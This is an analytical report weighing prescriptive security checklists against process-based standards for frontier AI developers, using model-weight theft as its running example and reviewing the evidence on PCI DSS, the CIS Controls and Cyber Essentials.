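# Prescriptive control checklists versus process-based standards for frontier AI safety

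## Two ways to write a safety requirement

Safety requirements for companies come in two broad kinds. A prescriptive rule specifies the controls (safeguards that lower a risk, such as encryption on a laptop or a guard on a saw) that a company must put in place. A process-based standard requires the company to identify its own risks, choose its own controls, check that they work and improve them. Regulators of food, chemicals, mines and railways have long used both kinds, as have the industry bodies that write rules for computer security. Lawmakers in Europe and California now face the same choice with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

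A prescriptive rule can require the wrong control, or one that made sense when officials wrote the rule but no longer does, while a process-based standard can produce many documents without improving safety. Which weakness does more damage is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one hazard to another.

### One hazard, four requirements

Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million and nearly $200 million for two leading models of the time. It estimated that running a stolen copy would cost the thief less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), with none of the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A rule-maker who wants to prevent the theft of weights could write the requirement in any of four forms.

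The most specific kind of requirement names a control. For example, developers must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, contains nearly this wording. An inspector can check whether the weights are encrypted. But a developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and encrypting the stored copy doesn't protect them from an employee whose job gives access to the decrypted copy.

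An outcome requirement sets a result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For model weights, it might require that a hired team of attackers, with a stated budget and three months to try, fail to copy them. The developer could use encryption, isolation, or a technique invented after officials wrote the rule. But passing the test shows only that one team failed, and a foreign intelligence service may have far more people and money than any team a regulator could hire.

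Under a process requirement, the developer must work out how thieves might reach the weights and what to do about it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) takes roughly this form. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they test for and handle catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", but the law doesn't specify which ones. An inspector can check that the framework exists and that the company follows it, but whether the practices are any good is a matter of judgement.

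The vaguest form is a general principle, such as a requirement to keep the weights adequately secure. The European code's passage on security begins with such a principle. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 National Academies study of safety rules for dangerous industries, gives a similar example: American employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure staff. A principle is unlikely to go out of date, but it gives a developer little idea in advance of what will satisfy an inspector. The question of what was adequate also tends to come up after something has gone wrong, which is too late for stolen weights because nobody can recall a copy.

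Named controls suit model weights unusually well because weights are a single digital object that a company can encrypt, register and lock away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with a developer's technical know-how, some of which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation. A rule-maker would struggle to name a control that would prevent this. The best form of requirement may therefore differ between assets, even within one company and when theft is the only concern.

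Real standards mix the forms. Under the European code's general commitment, a developer must define a goal that specifies which attackers its security should keep out. This is an outcome requirement, but the developer chooses the outcome. The code then lists specific controls, including encryption. Most of these are defaults, which a developer may replace with other controls that achieve the same objective if it justifies the substitution in a report to the EU's AI Office.

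Food regulators arrived at similar mixtures decades earlier. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how the US Department of Agriculture requires each meat plant to analyse its own hazards and plan against them, and also sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The limits would not be enough alone, because laboratories test only a few samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results come back. The National Academies found that regulators of high-hazard industries tend to combine rules aimed at particular dangers with duties to run a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation handles risk.

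### When a duty to plan makes sense

Regulation scholars Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts, and specifies the equipment it must use or the steps it must take. Performance-based regulation applies to the firm's output, and sets limits such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based regulation, which is a process-based standard with the force of law, applies when the firm plans. It requires the firm to look for hazards, write procedures to address them, monitor the results and correct what fails.

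The labels cause a good deal of confusion. As the National Academies point out, a duty to carry out a risk analysis is also "prescriptive" in the ordinary sense, since it prescribes an action, and some regulators use "performance-based" for outcome requirements and management duties alike. Their own scheme rests on two distinctions. A rule can command a means or an end, and it can address one pathway to the harm ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). With theft of the weights as the whole problem, the four forms line up like this:

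| Form | Requirement for weights | Coglianese and Lazer | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named control | Encrypt them to a stated strength | Technology-based | Micro-means |
| Outcome requirement | A test attack of stated strength must fail | Performance-based | Micro-ends |
| Risk process | Assess the threats, then write and follow a plan | Management-based | Macro-means |
| General principle | Keep them adequately secure | No separate type | Macro-ends |

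According to Coglianese and Lazer, the choice depends on how hard it is for a government to get information. Where officials can easily measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, they can set a limit and let firms find the least expensive way to meet it. Where firms are similar and their technology is stable, officials can work out one good control and require it everywhere. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where firms differ widely, "both across locations and over time", and results are hard to measure. A firm in such an industry knows far more about its own hazards than an inspector could learn, and management-based regulation is meant to make use of that knowledge.

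Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to examine whether a firm will cooperate. Planning costs the firm an amount C. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative and which the firm learns only by planning. The regulator sets an expected penalty P1 for not planning and P2 for planning but not acting. Once the firm has a plan, it carries it out if M is greater than −P2, meaning that any loss from acting is smaller than the penalty. Without penalties, the firm plans only if the expected value of M exceeds C.

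Suppose a firm that plans has a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving and otherwise gains nothing. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator makes firms carry out whatever they find, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a measure that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not looking. An AI developer faces much the same problem when a positive test for a dangerous capability would oblige it to delay a release. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator that requires firms to act on their plans must also require at least some planning. They think the most common case is probably the hardest one, in which a firm left alone would neither plan enough nor act.

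They also warn that if a government cannot name a good control or measure the result, it may be unable to recognise good management for the same reasons. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judged that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

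### Do frontier AI developers fit the conditions?

Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models with enormous amounts of computing power, test them, sell access to them and use them in their own research. Lawmakers worry most about harms such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Events of that size are rare in any industry, so a year without one is little evidence that a developer is safe. Smaller incidents are hard to count. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. In 2024 RAND knew of one leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. According to the European Commission's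 code, information about the run-up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer learns of the incident. Official figures barely exist, and California's emergency office is not due to start publishing yearly summaries of incidents until January 2027.

So results are hard to measure, but the condition that firms differ widely is less clearly met. The American chemical-safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, from refineries to water-treatment works. The experts who led the drafting of the European code assumed that it would apply to between five and fifteen companies, few enough for a well-staffed regulator to get to know each one. The technology, however, does vary from year to year. The case for process-based standards in frontier AI therefore depends heavily on the speed of that change. This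 matters for proposals such as that of Jonas Schuett and colleagues, who would begin with principles and add specific rules later, and that of Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, who favour management-based regulation. The case is much weaker for any controls that stay sound for many years.

### What could show that a rule reduces harm

Claiming that a rule reduces harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule. Researchers can only estimate the latter, and their methods differ greatly in reliability. An article in The Regulatory Review ranks randomised experiments first, then statistical studies of existing data, then carefully matched case studies. Two even weaker kinds of evidence are very common in security.

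The weakest is expert mapping, in which specialists list the ways an attack could happen and judge which controls would block it. RAND's study of model weight security is a careful example. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and looked for real cases of each attack method. They identified 38 methods and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The feasibility scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Such a map is useful for deciding what to put in a rule, but not for judging whether companies subject to the rule have fewer models stolen.

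Before-and-after comparisons provide some quantitative evidence. After Massachusetts required firms to plan for using fewer toxic chemicals, the state reported that their use fell by 41% and toxic emissions by 87% between 1990 and 1999, and attributed the declines at least partly to the law. But Coglianese and Lazer note that emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states without a comparable law. They say their own before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

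Comparing firms that follow a standard with firms that do not avoids the problem of general trends, since both groups are observed over the same years. But it introduces selection bias, the error that arises when firms that adopt a standard already differed from those that do not. Comparisons based on certification, an outside assessor's statement that an organisation meets a standard, are especially prone to this bias. Imagine 1,000 firms, half careful and half careless. Each year, 4% of the careful firms and 12% of the careless ones have a security incident, and certification does not change these rates. Careful firms are more likely to seek certification, so 400 of them are certified, compared with 100 of the careless firms.

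| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400 firms, 16 incidents | 100 firms, 4 incidents |
| Careless firms | 100 firms, 12 incidents | 400 firms, 48 incidents |
| All firms | 500 firms, 28 incidents (5.6%) | 500 firms, 52 incidents (10.4%) |

Certified firms have 46% fewer incidents, but if the law required all 1,000 firms to be certified, there would still be 80 incidents a year.

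In a matched comparison, researchers try to remove the bias by comparing each certified firm with a similar uncertified one. In the table, the difference disappears when careful firms are compared with careful firms (4% against 4%). But databases don't record carefulness, so researchers match on size, industry or past incidents instead, and any differences those miss still bias the result.

Natural experiments do better, because something outside the firms' control, such as a state border or a threshold, determines which of them fall under the rule. California's law, for example, places its fuller duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and firms just above such a threshold should otherwise be much like firms just below it. In a randomised experiment, the regulator chooses at random which firms the rule covers. With enough firms, the two groups will have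 about the same proportion of careful firms and be similar in other ways, including ones nobody thought to record. Governments seldom run such experiments. The OECD's *Unleashing the Policy Potential of Rigorous Impact Evaluation and Randomised Trials* (2025) attributes their limited use of rigorous evaluation in general to technical and political barriers.

Even the best-designed trial cannot show whether a rule works if there are too few incidents to compare. Suppose that ten AI developers each have a 5% chance per year of having their model weights stolen, and that a new rule would halve it. A regulator applies the rule to five of them, chosen at random, and waits four years. On average, there would be one theft among the five without the rule and half a theft among the five with it. There is a 36% chance that the five without the rule have no thefts, in which case the trial cannot show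 any benefit. For now, evidence on which kind of rule works has to come mostly from industries with thousands of firms and frequent losses, such as the payment-card business.

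## PCI DSS, the security rules for payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for companies that store, process or transmit payment-card data. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each ran their own security programme for merchants until rising card fraud led them to merge these into one standard, published in December 2004. In 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. The card companies had good reason to impose rules on merchants. When a shop loses card numbers, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the loss from the resulting fraud, so a shop left to itself will tend to spend too little on protecting the numbers.

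PCI DSS is mostly prescriptive and has covered a very large number of firms for two decades, so it is one of the best places to look for evidence on whether requiring specific controls reduces harm. That evidence is weaker than the standard's age and reach would suggest, but it is quite informative about how such rules fail.

### Twelve requirements

The current text, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), runs to more than 370 pages. Its twelve principal requirements require firms to control network traffic, configure systems securely, protect stored card data, encrypt card data sent over public networks, guard against malicious software, keep their own software secure, give access only to staff who need it, identify every user, restrict physical access, log activity, test security regularly and maintain a security policy. The list overlaps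 heavily with general security checklists such as the CIS Controls, which CIS has mapped to PCI DSS.

The top-level requirements are close to general principles, and the specific controls are listed beneath them. One rule under the third requirement reads, "Sensitive authentication data must not be stored after authorization, even if encrypted." The term covers PINs, the full contents of the magnetic stripe and the short verification code printed on the card. An assessor can search a merchant's database for these, and the merchant fails if any are found. *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (Jones and Chan, 2015), written by two Visa security managers, quotes another rule from the version then in force, which required firms to "implement audit trails to link all access to system components to each individual user". A shop whose staff share one password cannot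 comply with that rule.

### Contracts, fines and checks

The PCI Security Standards Council (2018) says that it writes the rules but doesn't enforce them. The card companies enforce them through contracts. They can fine a merchant's bank when the merchant breaks the rules, and the bank passes the fine on to the merchant. The heaviest penalty is exclusion from the card networks. In 2005 thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from CardSystems, an American payment processor that had kept unencrypted data its contracts required it to delete. Visa and American Express stopped using the company, and a competitor bought it before the end of the year.

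Merchants that take more card payments face closer checks. Those with more than six million transactions a year need an on-site audit by a council-approved assessor, as do some with between one and six million. Smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and hire a firm to scan their systems over the internet every quarter.

The questionnaire relies heavily on merchants to answer truthfully. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) judged that 271 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant version concerned company policies or software features that no outsider could check automatically. Of the other 69, a scan could verify 31. They also found no direct legal penalty for untruthful answers. A merchant that gives them risks a fine mainly if a breach later exposes them.

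### Do compliant firms have fewer breaches?

Verizon, the American telecoms company, sells PCI DSS assessments and also investigates breaches. In 2010 it compared about 200 assessments of its clients from 2008 and 2009 with the payment-card breaches it had investigated. Breached firms were 50% less likely to be compliant than the clients, only 22% of which were compliant at first assessment. If Verizon used that 22% figure in its comparison, about 11% of the breached firms were compliant, and compliant firms would have suffered breaches at a little under half the rate of the others.

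The study's design can't establish that effect, though it would be a large one. Verizon's investigators judged the breached firms after they knew something had failed and were looking for it, while its assessors judged the clients in the ordinary way. The two groups may also have differed in size, industry or general competence, and Verizon reported no attempt to match them. Verizon also had an interest in the result because it sells help with compliance.

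A survey the following year had a similar weakness. The security vendor Imperva paid for the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to question 670 security practitioners. According to eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011), 64% of compliant organisations reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38% of the rest. Yet some 88% of the practitioners did not agree that the rules had affected the number of breaches at their organisation, and only a third thought compliance was worth its cost.

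Selection bias could account for much of the gap between 64% and 38%. Self-reporting adds an error that could widen or narrow the gap. Staff at a compliant firm may be reluctant to admit a breach, but a firm that breaks the rules by keeping no logs may never notice one.

Jones and Chan reviewed forensic reports from Visa's records on breached American merchants. Among small merchants, which accounted for 93% of breaches worldwide in 2014 and 2015, common failings were shared passwords, remote access that was always switched on, and no anti-malware software. A short list of named controls would probably have made these attacks harder. None of the small merchants in the reports had completed a compliance check before the breach, but Jones and Chan don't give the proportion of unbreached small merchants that had completed one. If that was also close to zero, the finding is weak evidence that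 checks help.

A researcher with access to breach records could get better evidence from a natural experiment, comparing merchants just above six million transactions a year, which must have an audit, with those just below, some of which don't need one. This would show what audits add, which is a narrower question than whether the controls work.

### The claim that no compliant firm is breached

Target, an American retailer, was considered PCI DSS compliant when thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from it in 2013. Many other breached firms have also said they were compliant. Vijayan (2015), a technology journalist, reported the PCI council's response that fully compliant companies cannot be breached, so any breached company cannot have been compliant.

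If a breach is proof of non-compliance, no breach can count against the standard. The claim that compliant firms are not breached would then hold even for a standard that had nothing to do with security. Testing the claim requires judging which firms are compliant before any breach occurs, and not revising those judgments afterward. On that basis, Target counts as a compliant firm that was breached.

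Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* offered evidence that is not circular in this way, because its investigators looked for specific missing controls. In ten years of investigations, they had found no company that was compliant when it was breached. This is not decisive, because very few firms were fully compliant at any given moment. When Verizon checked firms partway between their annual assessments, 7.5% were fully compliant in 2012, 11.1% in 2013 and 20% in 2014. Even if the standard did nothing, roughly 80% to 90% of breached firms would have been out of compliance. In that case, with a compliance rate of 10%, there is a 12% chance that 20 randomly chosen breached firms would include no compliant one.

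Hindsight is a better explanation than luck, which is unlikely because Verizon's team presumably investigated far more than 20 breaches in ten years. Full compliance means meeting every applicable item, and Rahaman and colleagues counted 79 detailed items under the twelve requirements. A firm with a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would meet all 79 less than 2% of the time. An investigator who examines a breached firm closely enough will nearly always find something missing, whether or not the gap let the thieves in. Assessors also disagree with one another. "PCI is not black and white; it's gray," the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told Vijayan, adding that many decisions depend on the assessor's opinion.

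Jones and Chan give the most plausible account of what happened at large merchants. Most of those breached had passed their assessment, but by the time of the breach their systems no longer matched what the assessor had seen. This partly supports the council, since the controls might well have stopped the thieves if they had still been in place. But a regulator needs to know what happens when it imposes the rule on real firms, including those that pass an inspection and then stop maintaining the controls. If most firms can't keep a set of controls running, that is a weakness in the rule as well as in the firms.

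### How long compliance lasts

Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* shows how common such lapses are. Its figures come from interim checks made several months before the annual assessment, and nearly all the firms checked had passed a previous assessment.

| Year | Firms with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
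| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Full compliance fell sharply after 2020, but the other column shows no such decline. In 2023 the average firm was missing fewer controls than in 2015. The full-compliance figures in the first column are also less reliable than they look. In 2018 Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year to its database, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The percentages in the 2024 report fit much smaller samples, of 34 firms for 2022 and 63 for 2023, so the fall from 32.4% to 14.3% would be a change from 11 firms out of 34 to 9 out of 63. Verizon warns that the pandemic reduced the data for 2021 and 2022, and suspects that preparing for a new version of the standard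 distracted firms in 2023. Earlier figures are inconsistent too, since Verizon (2016) had put full compliance in 2015 at 37.1%, not 48.4%.

The differences between requirements are more useful than the trend. In 2023, 90.5% of firms fully met the requirement to encrypt card data on public networks, but only 47.6% fully met the requirement to test security regularly. Testing had the lowest rate of full compliance every year from 2014 to 2023. Encryption mostly keeps running once a firm has set it up, whereas testing lapses unless somebody repeats it each quarter. The weakest item within the requirement on secure configuration was also a recurring task, keeping an up-to-date inventory of systems. Even a list of controls as specific as PCI DSS therefore depends on a management system to keep the controls working.

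Annual inspections at least prompt some repairs. In *Verizon*, Prince (2010) quotes Wade Baker, then Verizon's director of risk intelligence: "Companies suck in their gut for inspection and then exhale once it's all over." Baker thought temporary fixes were still better than the steady decline that would happen without them.

### A test of the scanning firms

Rahaman and colleagues examined how well outsiders check named controls at online shops. They built a working shop with a dummy payment system and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of these from outside, and the rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 to pass.

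The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services, which charged up to $2,995 a year. Four of the services were on the council's approved list. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service told them to fix, then had the site rescanned until it passed. This measured both what each service could find and how much it would let through.

The best service found 21 of the 29 detectable flaws and the worst found 7. All six certified the shop while serious flaws remained. The approved services left between 7 and 18 flaws in place, and the least thorough service, which was not on the approved list, left 25. None noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. None found the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form. This technique, called SQL injection, accounted for 24% of attacks on card data in Verizon's 2010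 report.

As the researchers acknowledge, some of these flaws are hard to detect from outside. The services' leniency about flaws they did detect is harder to excuse. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required a fix.

The researchers also ran a less intrusive scan of 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This figure is less certain than the experiment's results, because the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed an official scan but could not confirm it. In addition, 63% of the sites failed a test of whether a site verifies the code it loads from other companies' servers. Only one of the six commercial services had made the researchers fix that flaw in their own shop, so part of the 86% may reflect a disagreement about what the rules require.

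The experiment was small, with six services and one artificial shop, but the incentives suggest that the problem is general. The merchant chooses and pays the scanning firm, so a strict firm risks losing customers to a lenient one. Economists have studied this conflict of interest in a randomised experiment on who pays auditors. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it warns scanning firms or removes them from its list based on customers' feedback, but a merchant that has just passed an easy scan has little reason to complain. A rule-maker who chooses named controls because they are easy to verify still needs someone competent to verify them, preferably someone the inspected firm can't replace.

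### Rules that went out of date

For years PCI DSS required firms to make their staff change passwords at least every 90 days, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. But people who must keep changing a password tend to alter a digit at the end, which a thief can guess. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised organisations to stop forcing routine changes and to require a new password only when there was evidence of theft. PCI DSS did not relax its rule until version 4.0, published in March 2022, which exempted accounts that also need a second proof of identity and let firms monitor the remaining accounts for suspicious activity instead. The previous version remained valid until March 2024, almost seven years after the government's advice.

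Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with shared protocols. By late 2014, researchers had shown that attackers could break the older ones, SSL and early TLS. The council responded fairly quickly, issuing version 3.1 of the standard in April 2015, which gave firms until June 2016 to stop relying on these protocols. Many firms could not meet that deadline because some of their customers and payment partners had equipment that supported nothing newer, so in December 2015 the council postponed it by two years. When Rahaman and colleagues scanned their 1,203 sites in May 2019, almost a year after the postponed deadline, 62% still accepted TLS 1.0, the oldest version of TLS. They rated this a low-severity problem and did not count it among the flaws that should disqualify a site.

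More frequent revision would have helped with passwords, where the council was slow to drop a rule that experts had come to oppose. It would not have helped with encryption, where the council updated the rule within months but then had to wait for firms to comply.

Other parts of the standard have lasted well. The subjects of the twelve requirements have hardly changed since 2004. Being specific did not by itself make a rule short-lived. The ban on keeping verification codes is highly specific, but it is still current because it forbids an action and doesn't depend on a particular technology. A merchant that no longer has the codes cannot lose them, whatever methods thieves invent. The parts that aged badly were a number (90 days) and the names of acceptable protocols.

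### The customized approach

PCI DSS has long had an exception for firms that cannot follow a rule as written because of a legitimate technical or business constraint. These firms can use a "compensating control", meaning another safeguard that deals with the same risk. Verizon found that between 18% and 42% of firms used at least one in each year from 2015 to 2023. The exception was little use to a firm that could follow the rule but had a better way to deal with the risk.

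Version 4.0 added a second option, the customized approach. Most requirements now have a stated objective, which a firm may meet by its own means instead of installing the named control. For example, the objective of the 90-day password rule is to prevent anyone from using a stolen password indefinitely. A firm could try to achieve this by detecting unusual logins and blocking the account. In the terms used earlier for model weights, the firm replaces a named control with an outcome requirement, one rule at a time. The customized approach isn't available for some rules, such as the ban on storing verification codes.

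In return, the firm has to do a good deal of extra work. It has to describe its control, analyse the risk for each requirement it meets in this way, test the control and show that it keeps working. The assessor has to devise new test procedures, because the printed ones fit only the standard control. An assessor who helped to design or install the control may not test it. This is stricter than the rule for scanning firms, which is sensible because an outsider will find it harder to judge an unfamiliar control than to look for a familiar one.

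The PCI Security Standards Council says that substituting a firm's own controls for the listed ones works best for firms that already have robust security processes and strong risk management. A qualified assessor must also document the substitution, which rules out the many small merchants that only fill in a questionnaire. This sensibly lets a corner shop follow a list without employing a security expert, while a large bank can depart from the list if it can defend its reasons. The European code for AI similarly lets developers replace its default security controls. Frontier AI developers resemble the bank much more than the shop, so the option should suit them, provided that whoever reviews the substitute has the skill and independence to reject it.

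It is still unclear how well the customized approach works in payment security. The PCI Security Standards Council has published further guidance on it and on compensating controls, calling both options "often misunderstood". Version 4.0 became the only valid version in March 2024. In its 2024 report, Verizon thought it was too early to tell whether the new standard would help firms keep their controls working.

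## The CIS Controls and Cyber Essentials

The CIS Controls are a list of recommended security measures from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit. Unlike PCI DSS, they are voluntary and cover all of an organisation's systems. Britain's Cyber Essentials is a much shorter list that comes with a government-backed certificate. Insurers and researchers have data on thousands of firms that do or don't use measures like these. One study does more than Verizon's comparisons did to separate the effect of a control from the effect of the kind of firm that installs it.

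### A long list and a short one

A consortium of companies, government agencies and individuals wrote the first version of the list in 2008, and CIS took it over in 2015. The list now has 18 controls, which cover broad subjects such as account management and data recovery. The controls contain 153 specific measures called safeguards, according to CIS's *18 is the new 20*.

Many safeguards name a control, such as multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity on top of a password, for anyone who logs in to the network from outside. Others prescribe a process. Safeguard 4.1 tells an organisation to set up a secure configuration process, document it and review it every year, but lets the organisation choose the settings. In its own analysis, CIS rated this process requirement the most effective of all the safeguards against the five main types of attack.

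CIS sorts the safeguards by cost and difficulty into three implementation groups. It recommends that every organisation start with the 56 in the first group, which it calls essential cyber hygiene, and that those with more sensitive data or more capable attackers add the others. A safeguard in the first group is affordable, but it doesn't necessarily prevent more attacks than one in the third.

Specialists from government, industry and universities revise the list by consensus. Version 8 (May 2021) reorganised it by activity instead of by who manages each device, and extended it to data held in the cloud. Version 8.1 (June 2024) added material on governance but did not move any safeguards between groups. For AI, CIS (2026) did not change the list. It published three companion guides that apply the list to language models, AI agents and the connections between agents and other software, so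 the guidance can change quickly without frequent revisions to the list.

Asking specialists which controls matter most gives a regulator little help in deciding what to leave out of a rule. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 security practitioners about the 20 controls then on the CIS list. Most rated every one effective or very effective. When the researchers asked each practitioner to pick up to three as the most effective, no control got more than seven votes.

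Cyber Essentials began with a much narrower question. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces it to a government investigation of attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but had used ordinary techniques, and at least one of five controls would have stopped each attack:

- firewalls, which filter traffic into and out of a network
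- secure configuration, such as changing default passwords
- user access control, including MFA
- malware protection
- security update management, which means installing software fixes

Cyber Essentials started in 2014, and its basic set of controls is still the same. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year, and some government contracts require one. In the year to March 2025, organisations obtained 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. The Record reported in 2024 that fewer than 1% of Britain's more than 5 million eligible organisations were certified.

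### Techniques covered and attacks prevented

CIS's main evidence for its list is the Community Defense Model, which compares the safeguards with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. CIS took the five main types of attack from Verizon's breach data, listed the techniques used in each, and counted how many of them at least one safeguard addresses. In the second version (CIS, 2021), the first implementation group covered 77% of the techniques in the five types of attack, and the full list covered 91%. For ransomware, in which attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, the figures were 78% and 92%.

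The 97 safeguards outside the first group add only 14 percentage points of coverage. That is a sensible reason to start with the first group, but the percentages are easy to misread as the share of attacks the safeguards would prevent.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and at each step the attacker can use any of ten techniques. The safeguards block eight of the ten, so coverage is 80%. An attacker who tries one technique at random at each step, and gives up when it fails, will succeed 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). An attacker who keeps trying will find an unblocked technique at every step and always succeed. So safeguards with 80% coverage could stop nearly every attack or none, depending on how persistent the attackers are.

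The counting rule is also generous, because CIS counts a technique as covered if a safeguard can either mitigate or detect it, and detecting an intruder only helps if somebody responds in time. The mapping also assumes that the safeguards are in place everywhere and working. Mitchell (2020) describes the first version of the model in *Center for Internet Security white paper matches controls to cyber attack techniques*. In that version, the basic group covered 100% of the techniques for misuse by insiders, which does not mean that basic hygiene stops every dishonest employee.

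These figures also influence other lists. A research centre at Indiana University (CACR) scored CIS safeguards by how often each appeared in three sources and picked 12 as the best supported. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* names the Community Defense Model as one of the three sources, so the list of 12 partly reflects that model's assumptions.

In 2015 researchers at Lancaster University sampled 200 known software flaws at random and found that 137 would have affected at least one of four imaginary companies. The five Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, point out that attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws, and that the researchers assumed companies install fixes promptly. Much of the result was also close to true by definition, because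 installing the fix for a flaw removes it. The official *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024) nevertheless repeated the figure as 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities "mitigated", without saying that some were only partly mitigated.

### Forty-five real incidents

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, obtained reports on 50 real breaches from a company that manages security for other firms, and 45 had enough detail to use. For each of these, they drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the damage to the events that made it possible. To encrypt a company's files, for example, an intruder might have to enter the network, spread to other machines and then run the ransomware. The researchers marked every point where a control could have interrupted the attack.

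The five controls alone could have stopped 25 of the 45 attacks at the earliest point. Another 19 required a combination of these and additional controls, such as staff training, monitoring or backups, and one required only an additional control. The number that the five controls could handle alone falls from 25 to 17 if they have to deal with the whole opening phase of an attack, and not only its earliest events.

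The five controls alone would have been enough at the earliest point in 12 of the 13 cases where attackers had exploited a software flaw, but in only 1 of the 15 where they had used phishing, meaning messages that trick staff into opening a file or giving away a password. A short list of technical controls therefore seems to be much better at stopping attackers who exploit software than those who trick staff.

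This is still a judgement made in hindsight, and an attacker who met a working control might have tried something else. "Could have stopped" also assumes that the control works properly. Firewalls were relevant in 39 of the 45 cases, but nearly every company has a firewall, so in many of these cases the fault was presumably in its settings. An inspector who checked only that a firewall was present might have passed many of the victims.

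### Insurance claims

Insurers know which of their customers had losses, so they can compare firms that have a control with firms that don't. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and reports of possible claims. For each control, it divided the claim rate among firms without the control by the rate among firms with it. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have a claim.

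| Measure | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on each computer | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aiming to fix high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Aiming to fix critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, so a control's ratio also reflects the effects of everything else that tends to accompany it. Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but 96% of the firms had it. In a sample of 1,000 firms, only 40 would lack it, and those 40 would probably lack many other safeguards too. A few claims among them could also change the ratio considerably.

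The two rows on fixing flaws are also odd. Critical flaws are worse than high-severity ones, so fixing them quickly should matter more, but the ratio for critical flaws is lower. The most likely explanation is that very few firms set themselves a one-week deadline for high-severity flaws, and those that do are unusually well run.

MFA gave the strangest result. Firms that required it for every administrator account had a ratio of 0.85, which means they were about 18% more likely to have a claim than firms that did not. Hardly anyone believes that requiring MFA makes a claim more likely, so this result is probably an error. The method could produce an equally large error in the other direction, so ratios of about 1.5 deserve little weight, including the 1.44 for firms that required MFA for remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

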